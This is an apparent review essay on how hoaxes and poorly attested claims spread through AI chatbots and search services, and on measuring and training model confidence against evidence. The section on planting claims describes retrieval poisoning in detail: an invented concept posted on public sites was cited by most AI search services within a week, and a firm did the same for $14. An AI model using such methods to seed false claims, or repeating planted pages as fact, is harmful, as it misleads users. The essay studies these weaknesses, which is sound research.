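The invented eye disease bixonimania spread in a similar way, this time partly through chatbots. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), two posts appeared on the blogging site Medium on 15 March 2024, and the preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May. Copilot was already describing the disease in April, so its answer rested either on the blog posts alone or on a preprint less than a week old. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who invented the disease, told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she had expected the preprints not to get through. When she described only symptoms, the chatbots first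 suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions, and named bixonimania after she had ruled those out.

Then a peer-reviewed journal article cited a preprint and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström says this made the chatbots treat the disease as better established, though she gives no figures. A search could now turn up blogs, preprints and a journal article that all traced back to one team's hoax.

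The preprints contained plenty of clues that they were a hoax, such as thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and a lead author whose name translates as "lying loser". The journal article repeated the claim about the disease but left out these clues, so its readers were less likely to spot the hoax. The newsletter aicentral reports that the journal, Cureus, retracted the article after Nature made inquiries. The story of the hoax also gained a false detail when a viral thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. That number is OpenAI's estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT receives each day.

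### Planting claims on purpose

One hoax can't show how often this happens. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, planted claims more systematically. They invented a concept, checked that none of ten AI search services knew of it, and published articles about it on nine public sites where ordinary users can post. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers, so the researchers could recognise them in later answers. Eight of the ten services cited the articles within a week. The table covers five of them, starting from the day each first cited an article:

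| Service | Answers citing a planted article | Answers repeating a planted detail |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 93.7% | 53.3% |
| Doubao | 85.7% | 65.7% |
| Google AI | 45.5% | 6.1% |
| Perplexity | 37.1% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 35.0% | 10.0% |

Counting only from the first citation makes the rates look high. Over the full week, and including articles on an invented product and on an opinion about a much-discussed subject, 17.5% of answers cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The services picked up the opinion least, probably because they had many other pages to choose from. The researchers then tried ten more invented topics with three posts each, and nine of the topics led to at least one citation or repeated detail.

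Liu and colleagues counted appearances of planted details in answers, so an answer that repeated a detail with a warning would count the same as one that endorsed it. For the invented topics, the questions also concerned things that only the planted articles described. An honest page about an obscure footbridge would also be the only source on its subject, so a service that refused to cite lone sources would exclude it too.

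More posts led to more citations, but not in proportion. One article on the Chinese site Sohu drew 24 citations, while a set of 20 articles drew 128. The comparison is rough because each number of articles was tested with a different invented topic. Where the posts appeared mattered more than how many there were. Forty posts on a self-hosted blog produced no citations in a week.

The researchers deleted all the articles after eleven days, but Doubao was still citing them on the fifteenth day. Anyone with a little money can plant false claims the same way. A marketing firm placed 13 posts about a fabricated research topic for $14, and one service cited a post within an hour.

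### What language models do to a story

Models increasingly do the retelling themselves. In Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, small models translated English texts into another language and back a hundred times. In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car. With Thai as the other language, the story survived two rounds fairly well. After ten rounds, it said that a bus had been fined $50,000 for dropping a rock. After fifty, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation and there had been an explosion. This story did gain a dramatic detail, but only after losing most of its facts. On news articles, facts disappeared roughly four to five times as fast through Thai as through French. Stricter prompts and less random sampling reduced the damage.

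Larger models mostly leave things out. For *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details in it. In each of a hundred chains, Gemini 3.0 Flash retold the story a hundred times, seeing only the previous version each time. On average, 8.8 details survived. Names and the central facts lasted best, while quotations, attributions and hedges were lost quickly. People found retold texts more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

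The instruction in that experiment was to share "the important parts", which encourages a model to drop the rest. Instructions can also make models seem more reliable than they are. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines an earlier study of rumours among 15 model agents and attributes their accurate retelling to an instruction to be as accurate as possible. Nobody knows what instructions websites typically give models when using them to rewrite news.

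Even a model told to keep the meaning often changes how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase or rewrite sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. Most of the models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences, it raised the certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. For example, an X-ray finding that might indicate lung disease can become one that does. Another model judged which version sounded more certain, and it matched the average human judgement better than a typical person did, but people agreed only weakly with each other. Belem and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people reporting scientific findings in the media strengthened about 30% of them.

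Ghafouri and Ferrara found a slightly different effect, in which both hedged and confident claims drift towards moderate confidence. The two results are compatible if many sentences in the other study started out more hedged than this moderate level.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, provide a way to describe such drift. They ran chains of 50 retellings with six models and measured properties such as toxicity and length. For each property they fitted a line,

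final value = I + s × initial value,

where I and s are constants. If s is between −1 and 1, repeating the process leads to a fixed point, I/(1 − s), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. Toxicity had the strongest attractors, close to zero, and instructions to continue a text pulled harder than instructions to rephrase it.

Readers can't easily undo the drift in certainty, and the formula shows why. With made-up values of I = 0.48 and s = 0.2, and certainty on a scale from 0 to 1, a witness's confident account at 0.9 ends up at 0.66, and a guess at 0.3 ends up at 0.54. The gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.12, and ordinary variation in wording could easily hide a gap that small. If the Tarnholt blogger had written "possibly 1911", later pages might not show that doubt.

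### Reading distance off a page

A page still contains some clues to how many times its claim has been retold. Quotations and attributions tend to disappear early, so a page that names its witness and includes the witness's doubts has probably been through fewer retellings. These clues work best when there have been few retellings. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text settled at about nine details, so a version from step 20 would look much like one from step 100.

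Forgers can also supply these clues. Liu and colleagues gave every planted article at least three signs of authority, such as statistics, attributed quotations or outside references. A model that rated a text as more reliable just because it contained quotations would have ranked those articles above an honest summary of the railway inspector's logbook.

Dates are a poor substitute because the date on a web page may be when someone wrote the text, uploaded it or last changed the layout. A scan of the logbook posted in 2026 would look 17 years newer than the 2009 blog post, although the inspector wrote the entry about a century earlier. Like Arrian, the person who posts the scan is late but has an excellent source. A model needs to know at least when the observer wrote and when the page appeared, and should give weight to the first date.

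None of the experiments on copies, track records or planted claims compares an early report of an event with a late one while keeping everything else equal, so we don't yet know whether models prefer the early one. Huang and colleagues trained models to ignore relays, but those relays repeated a report faithfully and were labelled. A test could use two invented documents about the footbridge: an inspector's note from the day of the flood, which gives 1912, and a memoir from fifty years later, which gives 1911. With likelihood ratios of 20 and 2, as in the earlier example of a careful observer and a late recollection, the odds are 10 to 1 for 1912, or 91%. Swapping the dates on which the two pages went online should not change that figure, but swapping the dates on which the documents were written should lower it to 9%. Researchers could then remove the dates and put a few retellings between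 each document and the page, to find out whether a model detects the retellings without labels.

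## Does a model's stated confidence follow the evidence for a claim?

Someone who asks an assistant about the Tarnholt footbridge sees a date and perhaps a figure such as "95% sure". The historians' rules help that person only if the figure is lower when the date rests on one blog and higher when three eyewitnesses support it. Most research on stated confidence checks calibration over a large set of questions, which is a weaker test. A model can be well calibrated on average and still be as sure of a much-copied rumour as of a well-attested fact.

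### An error that averages hide

Suppose a model answers questions about 1,000 claims that each go back to a single web page, and 60% of the claims are true. If the model states 0.95 for all of them, its Brier score is

0.6 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.0015 + 0.361, or about 0.36.

If it states 0.60 for all of them, its score is

0.6 × (0.60 − 1)² + 0.4 × 0.60² = 0.096 + 0.144 = 0.24.

No other single figure would score below 0.24. To do better, the model would have to distinguish true single-page claims from false ones.

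If the model also states 0.95 for 9,000 well-attested claims, of which 99% are true, then 9,510 of the 10,000 claims are true, or 95.1%, and the expected calibration error is only 0.001. The model looks almost perfectly calibrated, although its confidence in the single-page claims is 35 points too high. Its overall Brier score is 0.047, compared with 0.033 for a model that states 0.60 for the single-page claims and 0.99 for the well-attested ones, but a developer could easily attribute that difference to something else.

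The usual remedy is multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018. It requires a model's confidence to match its accuracy within each of several groups, at every level of confidence. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) defines a group's error as a weighted sum over the levels of confidence v:

error = sum of (share of the group's answers at v) × (accuracy of those answers − v)².

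For the single-page claims, the squared difference is (0.60 − 0.95)², or about 0.12, the same amount that the wrong figure added to the Brier score. For the well-attested claims, it is 0.0016. Groups may overlap, so the date of the flood could count both as local history and as a claim with one origin.

However, somebody has to choose the groups. That paper gives the example of grouping questions by topic, such as medicine, while *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (2024) suggests grouping texts by the sex or gender of the people they describe. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that even the theorem on facts seen once defines calibration relative to a chosen division of statements. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) uses embeddings of the text to look for regions of overconfidence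 without naming them in advance. This might reveal that a model is overconfident about village history, but probably not how many origins a claim has, because a copied sentence and an eyewitness's sentence can mean the same thing.

### Confidence that hardly moves

Many models' stated confidence contains little information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), models recommended items from several catalogues and rated their confidence out of 100. Average confidence ranged only from 67 to 86, although the share of recommended items that were in the catalogue varied widely. Each model stayed near its own level across catalogues, with Claude averaging 72.9 and Mistral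 84.8. Whether a model was overconfident therefore depended mainly on how hard the catalogue was.

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) investigates where such figures come from. For each answer, it finds ten training texts that resemble the question and answer and ten that resemble the statement of confidence, then estimates which set influenced the stated confidence more. The results suggest that models partly imitate how people express certainty, instead of relying on text about the subject. To the extent that a model writes "95% sure" out of imitation, the quality of the evidence for 1911 can't affect the figure.

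### Popular wrong answers

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared confidence with popularity directly. They took 12,210 questions with known answers, had GPT-4o write 20 wrong answers to each, and measured the popularity of every answer by its Wikipedia page views. They built several multiple-choice versions of each question, keeping the right answer but varying how popular the wrong ones were. On one question, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose the well-known Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less popular Marie de' Medici.

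Across 22 open models, average confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 however popular the chosen option was. Accuracy was 0.45 for the least popular choices and 0.03 for the most popular. A more detailed breakdown for one dataset gives slightly different figures and shows that accuracy didn't fall steadily:

| Popularity of the chosen option (most popular option = 1) | Average confidence | Accuracy |
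|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.3 | 0.526 | 0.464 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.572 | 0.565 |
| Above 0.7 | 0.524 | 0.035 |

The last row mostly reflects the design. According to the paper, the breakdown comes from the version in which all three wrong options are more popular than the right one. The most popular option is then always wrong, and even a model that chose at random would be wrong nearly every time it picked a very popular option. No model could have stated a suitably low confidence either, because "confidence" here is the probability of the chosen letter, and the highest of four probabilities can't be below 0.25.

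Overall accuracy is a fairer comparison. Averaged over the open models, it was 42.5% with randomly chosen wrong options, 43.8% when they were all more popular than the right one and 43.3% when they were all less popular. Popular wrong options didn't lower these models' accuracy on average, perhaps because some were famous but obviously irrelevant. Larger commercial models were less accurate when the wrong options were popular. On one set of 874 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 65.1% with random wrong options to 58.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 62.8% to 55.4%. But Abdallah and colleagues had only the final answers from these models, so the results don't show how confident they were.

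Page views also measure how many people look up Marguerite of Valois, not how many documents make a particular claim about her or how many of those documents are independent. The study is good evidence that fame can lead a model to a wrong answer, but only indirect evidence about rumours.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, false answers that came from the model's associations with a subject were concentrated among popular subjects, as were correct answers. Popularity therefore often couldn't separate the two. *I-CALM* (2026) tested prompts that promise points for correct answers and for declining to answer. For GPT-5 mini, adding guidance on honest behaviour gave the lowest calibration error on rare facts, but the points alone gave the lowest error on common ones, a difference that an average over both would have hidden.

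### Agreement with itself

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by how consistently it answers. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) tested models on 7,731 facts, each worded five ways. Its best measure takes the model's final answer, adds up the probabilities the model gave it in the wordings that produced it, and divides by five. If four wordings give the same answer with probability 0.9, the result is 0.72. For the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, calibration error was 0.053 with this measure, down from 0.267 with a single wording.

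A historian, though, would treat five answers from one model as copies of a single source. If the model learned 1911 from the forty pages, it may well answer 1911 however the question is worded. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports a few such cases among 99 trivia questions. DeepSeek Flash made nine mistakes, and for four of them it gave the same wrong answer in all three further attempts. The same happened with two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight mistakes. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than agreement between attempts did, but the comparison is weak because there were so few mistakes.

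Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, tested whether consistent answers change when the prompt contains misleading material. On 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts, adding misleading context reduced accuracy to 33.8%. In one example, the model had correctly named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis after other agents in the conversation agreed on Palis.

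Their explanation is that a model holds a fact more firmly if it also knows related facts. For each of 2,000 facts, they wrote an average of about eight related questions, such as questions about other events in the same person's career. The score for a fact is the share of correct answers to the main question multiplied by the geometric mean of the shares for the related questions. If a model always answers the main question and two related ones correctly, but answers each of two others correctly only half the time, the score is (1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/4), or about 0.71, even though the model is perfectly consistent on the main question.

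In the main tests, the misleading context took two forms. Either other agents or documents asserted the wrong answer, or they gave true but irrelevant facts about the wrong person, such as facts about Leibniz when the answer was Newton. The table covers only facts that each model had answered with perfect consistency, and a milder test with a single piece of misleading material from other agents:

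| Model | Loss of accuracy, lowest-scoring 35% of facts | Loss of accuracy, highest-scoring 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.8% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3 30B with thinking | 22.6% | 11.3% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 28.3% | 18.7% |

So the related questions revealed a weakness that repeated sampling had missed. They might also help show how well attested a claim is, since independent witnesses tend to report different details and copies repeat the same ones. A model that has read three accounts of the flood could know about the water level and the closed railway line, whereas forty copies of one sentence would teach it only the date. Xu and colleagues did not test this. A hoax can also supply related details, as when the invented disease bixonimania came with symptoms and a supposed cause.

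The test also can't distinguish a firm belief from a well-founded one. The model's original answer was always right, so refusing to change it was always correct. In the footbridge example, a model that had learned 1911 should defer to the inspector's logbook. The same problem affects Xu and colleagues' proposed training method, which teaches a model to give the same answer with or without distracting context. On 100 newly learned facts, average accuracy under pressure was 60.6% with this method, compared with 33.4% for the better of two standard methods. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use the method to protect a false belief from correction.

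### Training a model to state its confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess gets the same reward as an answer the model knew, and there is no penalty for always stating 100% confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, changed the reward so that it also depends on the stated confidence.

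Their model, a Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, reads a question, writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and then states a confidence p between 0 and 1. A program compares the answer with the reference answer. The reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. At a confidence of 0.9, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.3, it is 0.51 for a right answer and −0.09 for a wrong one. The training algorithm samples several responses to the same question and raises the probability of those with higher rewards than the others. Training therefore makes confident mistakes rarer and confident correct answers more common, and nobody has to supply the right confidence for each question.

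The formula is the Brier score in another form, since 2p − p² equals 1 − (1 − p)². If the answer is right with probability c, the expected reward is

c(2p − p²) − (1 − c)p² = c² − (p − c)².

This is highest when p equals c, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The reward is then c², which is larger for answers more likely to be right, so the model also has a reason to give its best answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues had already used the same reward and proved both properties in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025).

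A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. A model trained on a proper rule alone can score perfectly by giving a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence. Adding a point for a right answer prevents this with the Brier score, but not with every proper rule. Under the logarithmic rule, if a model has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence, its expected score is 0.5 for correctness and −0.69 for confidence, a total of −0.19. The absurd answer would score higher, at 0.

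On Guo and colleagues' calibration test, average confidence fell from 0.869 to 0.403 while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166. On a separate set of 2,500 questions, the share of wrong answers with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. That second evaluation also gives results for each of five datasets after training. The average confidence below follows from the paper's figures for right and wrong answers:

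| Dataset | Accuracy | Average confidence | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 50% | 0.033 |
| HotpotQA | 36% | 38% | 0.085 |
| MuSiQue | 14% | 23% | 0.089 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 28% | 44% | 0.164 |
| TriviaQA | 68% | 48% | 0.211 |

The model was 16 points too confident on 2WikiMultihopQA and about 20 points too cautious on TriviaQA. Across all five datasets the errors nearly cancel, so its average confidence (about 41%) is close to its average accuracy (about 39%). This real model's averages hide its errors on individual datasets, just as the averages in the worked example hid errors at individual levels of attestation.

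Damani and colleagues also found that calibration transfers only partly to new kinds of question. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on HotpotQA, whose questions come with paragraphs from Wikipedia. Its calibration error on that dataset was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained with the ordinary reward, with about the same accuracy. On six other datasets the error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with the ordinary reward and 0.40 before any training. They say the remaining error is often high, and their model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

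### Settled questions and unsettled claims

All this training needs a reference answer for each question. In the formula, c is the probability that the model's answer matches the reference. When the reference is wrong, this differs from the probability that the answer is true. If a training set took the date of the Tarnholt flood from the tourism site, the reward would teach the model to be confident in 1911, even though the scoring rule would still be proper.

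The reference answers in these experiments are mostly sound, because the datasets ask about settled facts, many of them from Wikipedia. But a model trained on them can learn to recognise when it is likely to be wrong without learning anything about evidence. When it gets a settled question wrong, it has usually forgotten the fact, never learned it or made a mistake in its reasoning, so obscure names and hesitant reasoning are good signs of an error. A rumour copied across forty pages may show neither sign, because the repetition has made it easy to recall. The phi4 model in the news-copying study almost stopped answering "Unsure" after reading three copies of one report, and training on settled questions does not specifically discourage this behaviour.

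A model's confidence can also determine when it searches. Guo and colleagues used low confidence as a signal to search, which raised accuracy on the five datasets from 25.9% for the untrained model without search to 41.6%. The trained model searched on only 48% of questions. An assistant that was wrongly sure of 1911 would not search and so would miss the logbook.

A better approach may be to vary attestation the way Damani and colleagues varied evidence. A HotpotQA question normally needs two of the paragraphs supplied with it. They removed neither of these from a third of the questions, one from another third and both from the rest, so the model had to learn to state less confidence when the evidence was incomplete. Researchers could similarly give the model sometimes one report and several copies of it, and sometimes several independent reports. The relays that Huang and colleagues used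 in training are close to this, but their prompts labelled each relay, and the model had to answer yes or no without stating a confidence.

To train a model on real claims, researchers could collect ones that were poorly attested when they first appeared but that better evidence later settled. For example, a newspaper might have printed a date from a single informant years before an archive released the official record. Such claims would not be typical, because people tend to check claims that are important or look suspicious. The share of false ones could therefore be much higher or lower than among claims that nobody has checked. A model trained on them would learn whether to raise or lower its confidence more reliably than it would learn by how much.

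### A direct test

None of the works cited here groups claims by their number of independent origins and then scores a model's confidence within each group. Abdallah and colleagues come closest in form because they report confidence and accuracy together, but they group by popularity. Pan, Lu and colleagues' question set records how many documents support each of two answers, but not how many of those documents are copies. What follows is therefore a proposal.

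The test could use the same kind of real claims as a test of whether models can find copies, with the claims' truth and origins known to the researchers but hidden from the model. Researchers would sort the claims into six groups by number of origins (one, two, or three or more) and number of pages (a few or dozens), so that the two numbers vary separately. They would also need to match the groups for subject and difficulty, since a model might otherwise be less sure of single-origin claims just because they concern smaller villages.

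The groups have to be fairly large. If 60% of the claims in a group are true, a sample of 100 gives that figure to within about 10 percentage points, and a sample of 400 to within about 5, so six groups of 400 would take 2,400 claims. The truth labels also need careful checking, because a correct answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer and colleagues had one model check biographical claims written by another. The checker marked 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, and the researchers had to correct 15 of those labels by hand.

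The model would answer and state its confidence first from its weights alone, then again with search. Researchers should ask for the confidence in several ways, because Meyer and colleagues found that equivalent prompts changed the stated figure for the same answer by an average of 4 to 8 points and moved 4–9% of answers across an 80% threshold. Researchers should also record the probability the model assigns to its answer, to test whether it reflects how well attested the claim is in ways the stated confidence doesn't.

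The main result would compare the gap in accuracy between claims with one origin and claims with three to the gap in the model's stated confidence. Suppose that, among claims found on dozens of pages, 60% of those with one origin are true, compared with 95% of those with three. If the model gets its answers from those pages, its confidence should be about 35 points higher for the second group. A model that stated 93% for the first group and 95% for the second would barely be following the evidence, even if its overall calibration were good.

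The same data would test whether frequency is evidence of truth. If people repeat true claims more often than false ones, single-origin claims found on dozens of pages should be true more often than those found on a few, and a model should be somewhat more confident in them. The share of true claims in each group would show how much more confident it should be. A model that just counted pages would raise its confidence too much, and one that ignored copies might not raise it enough.
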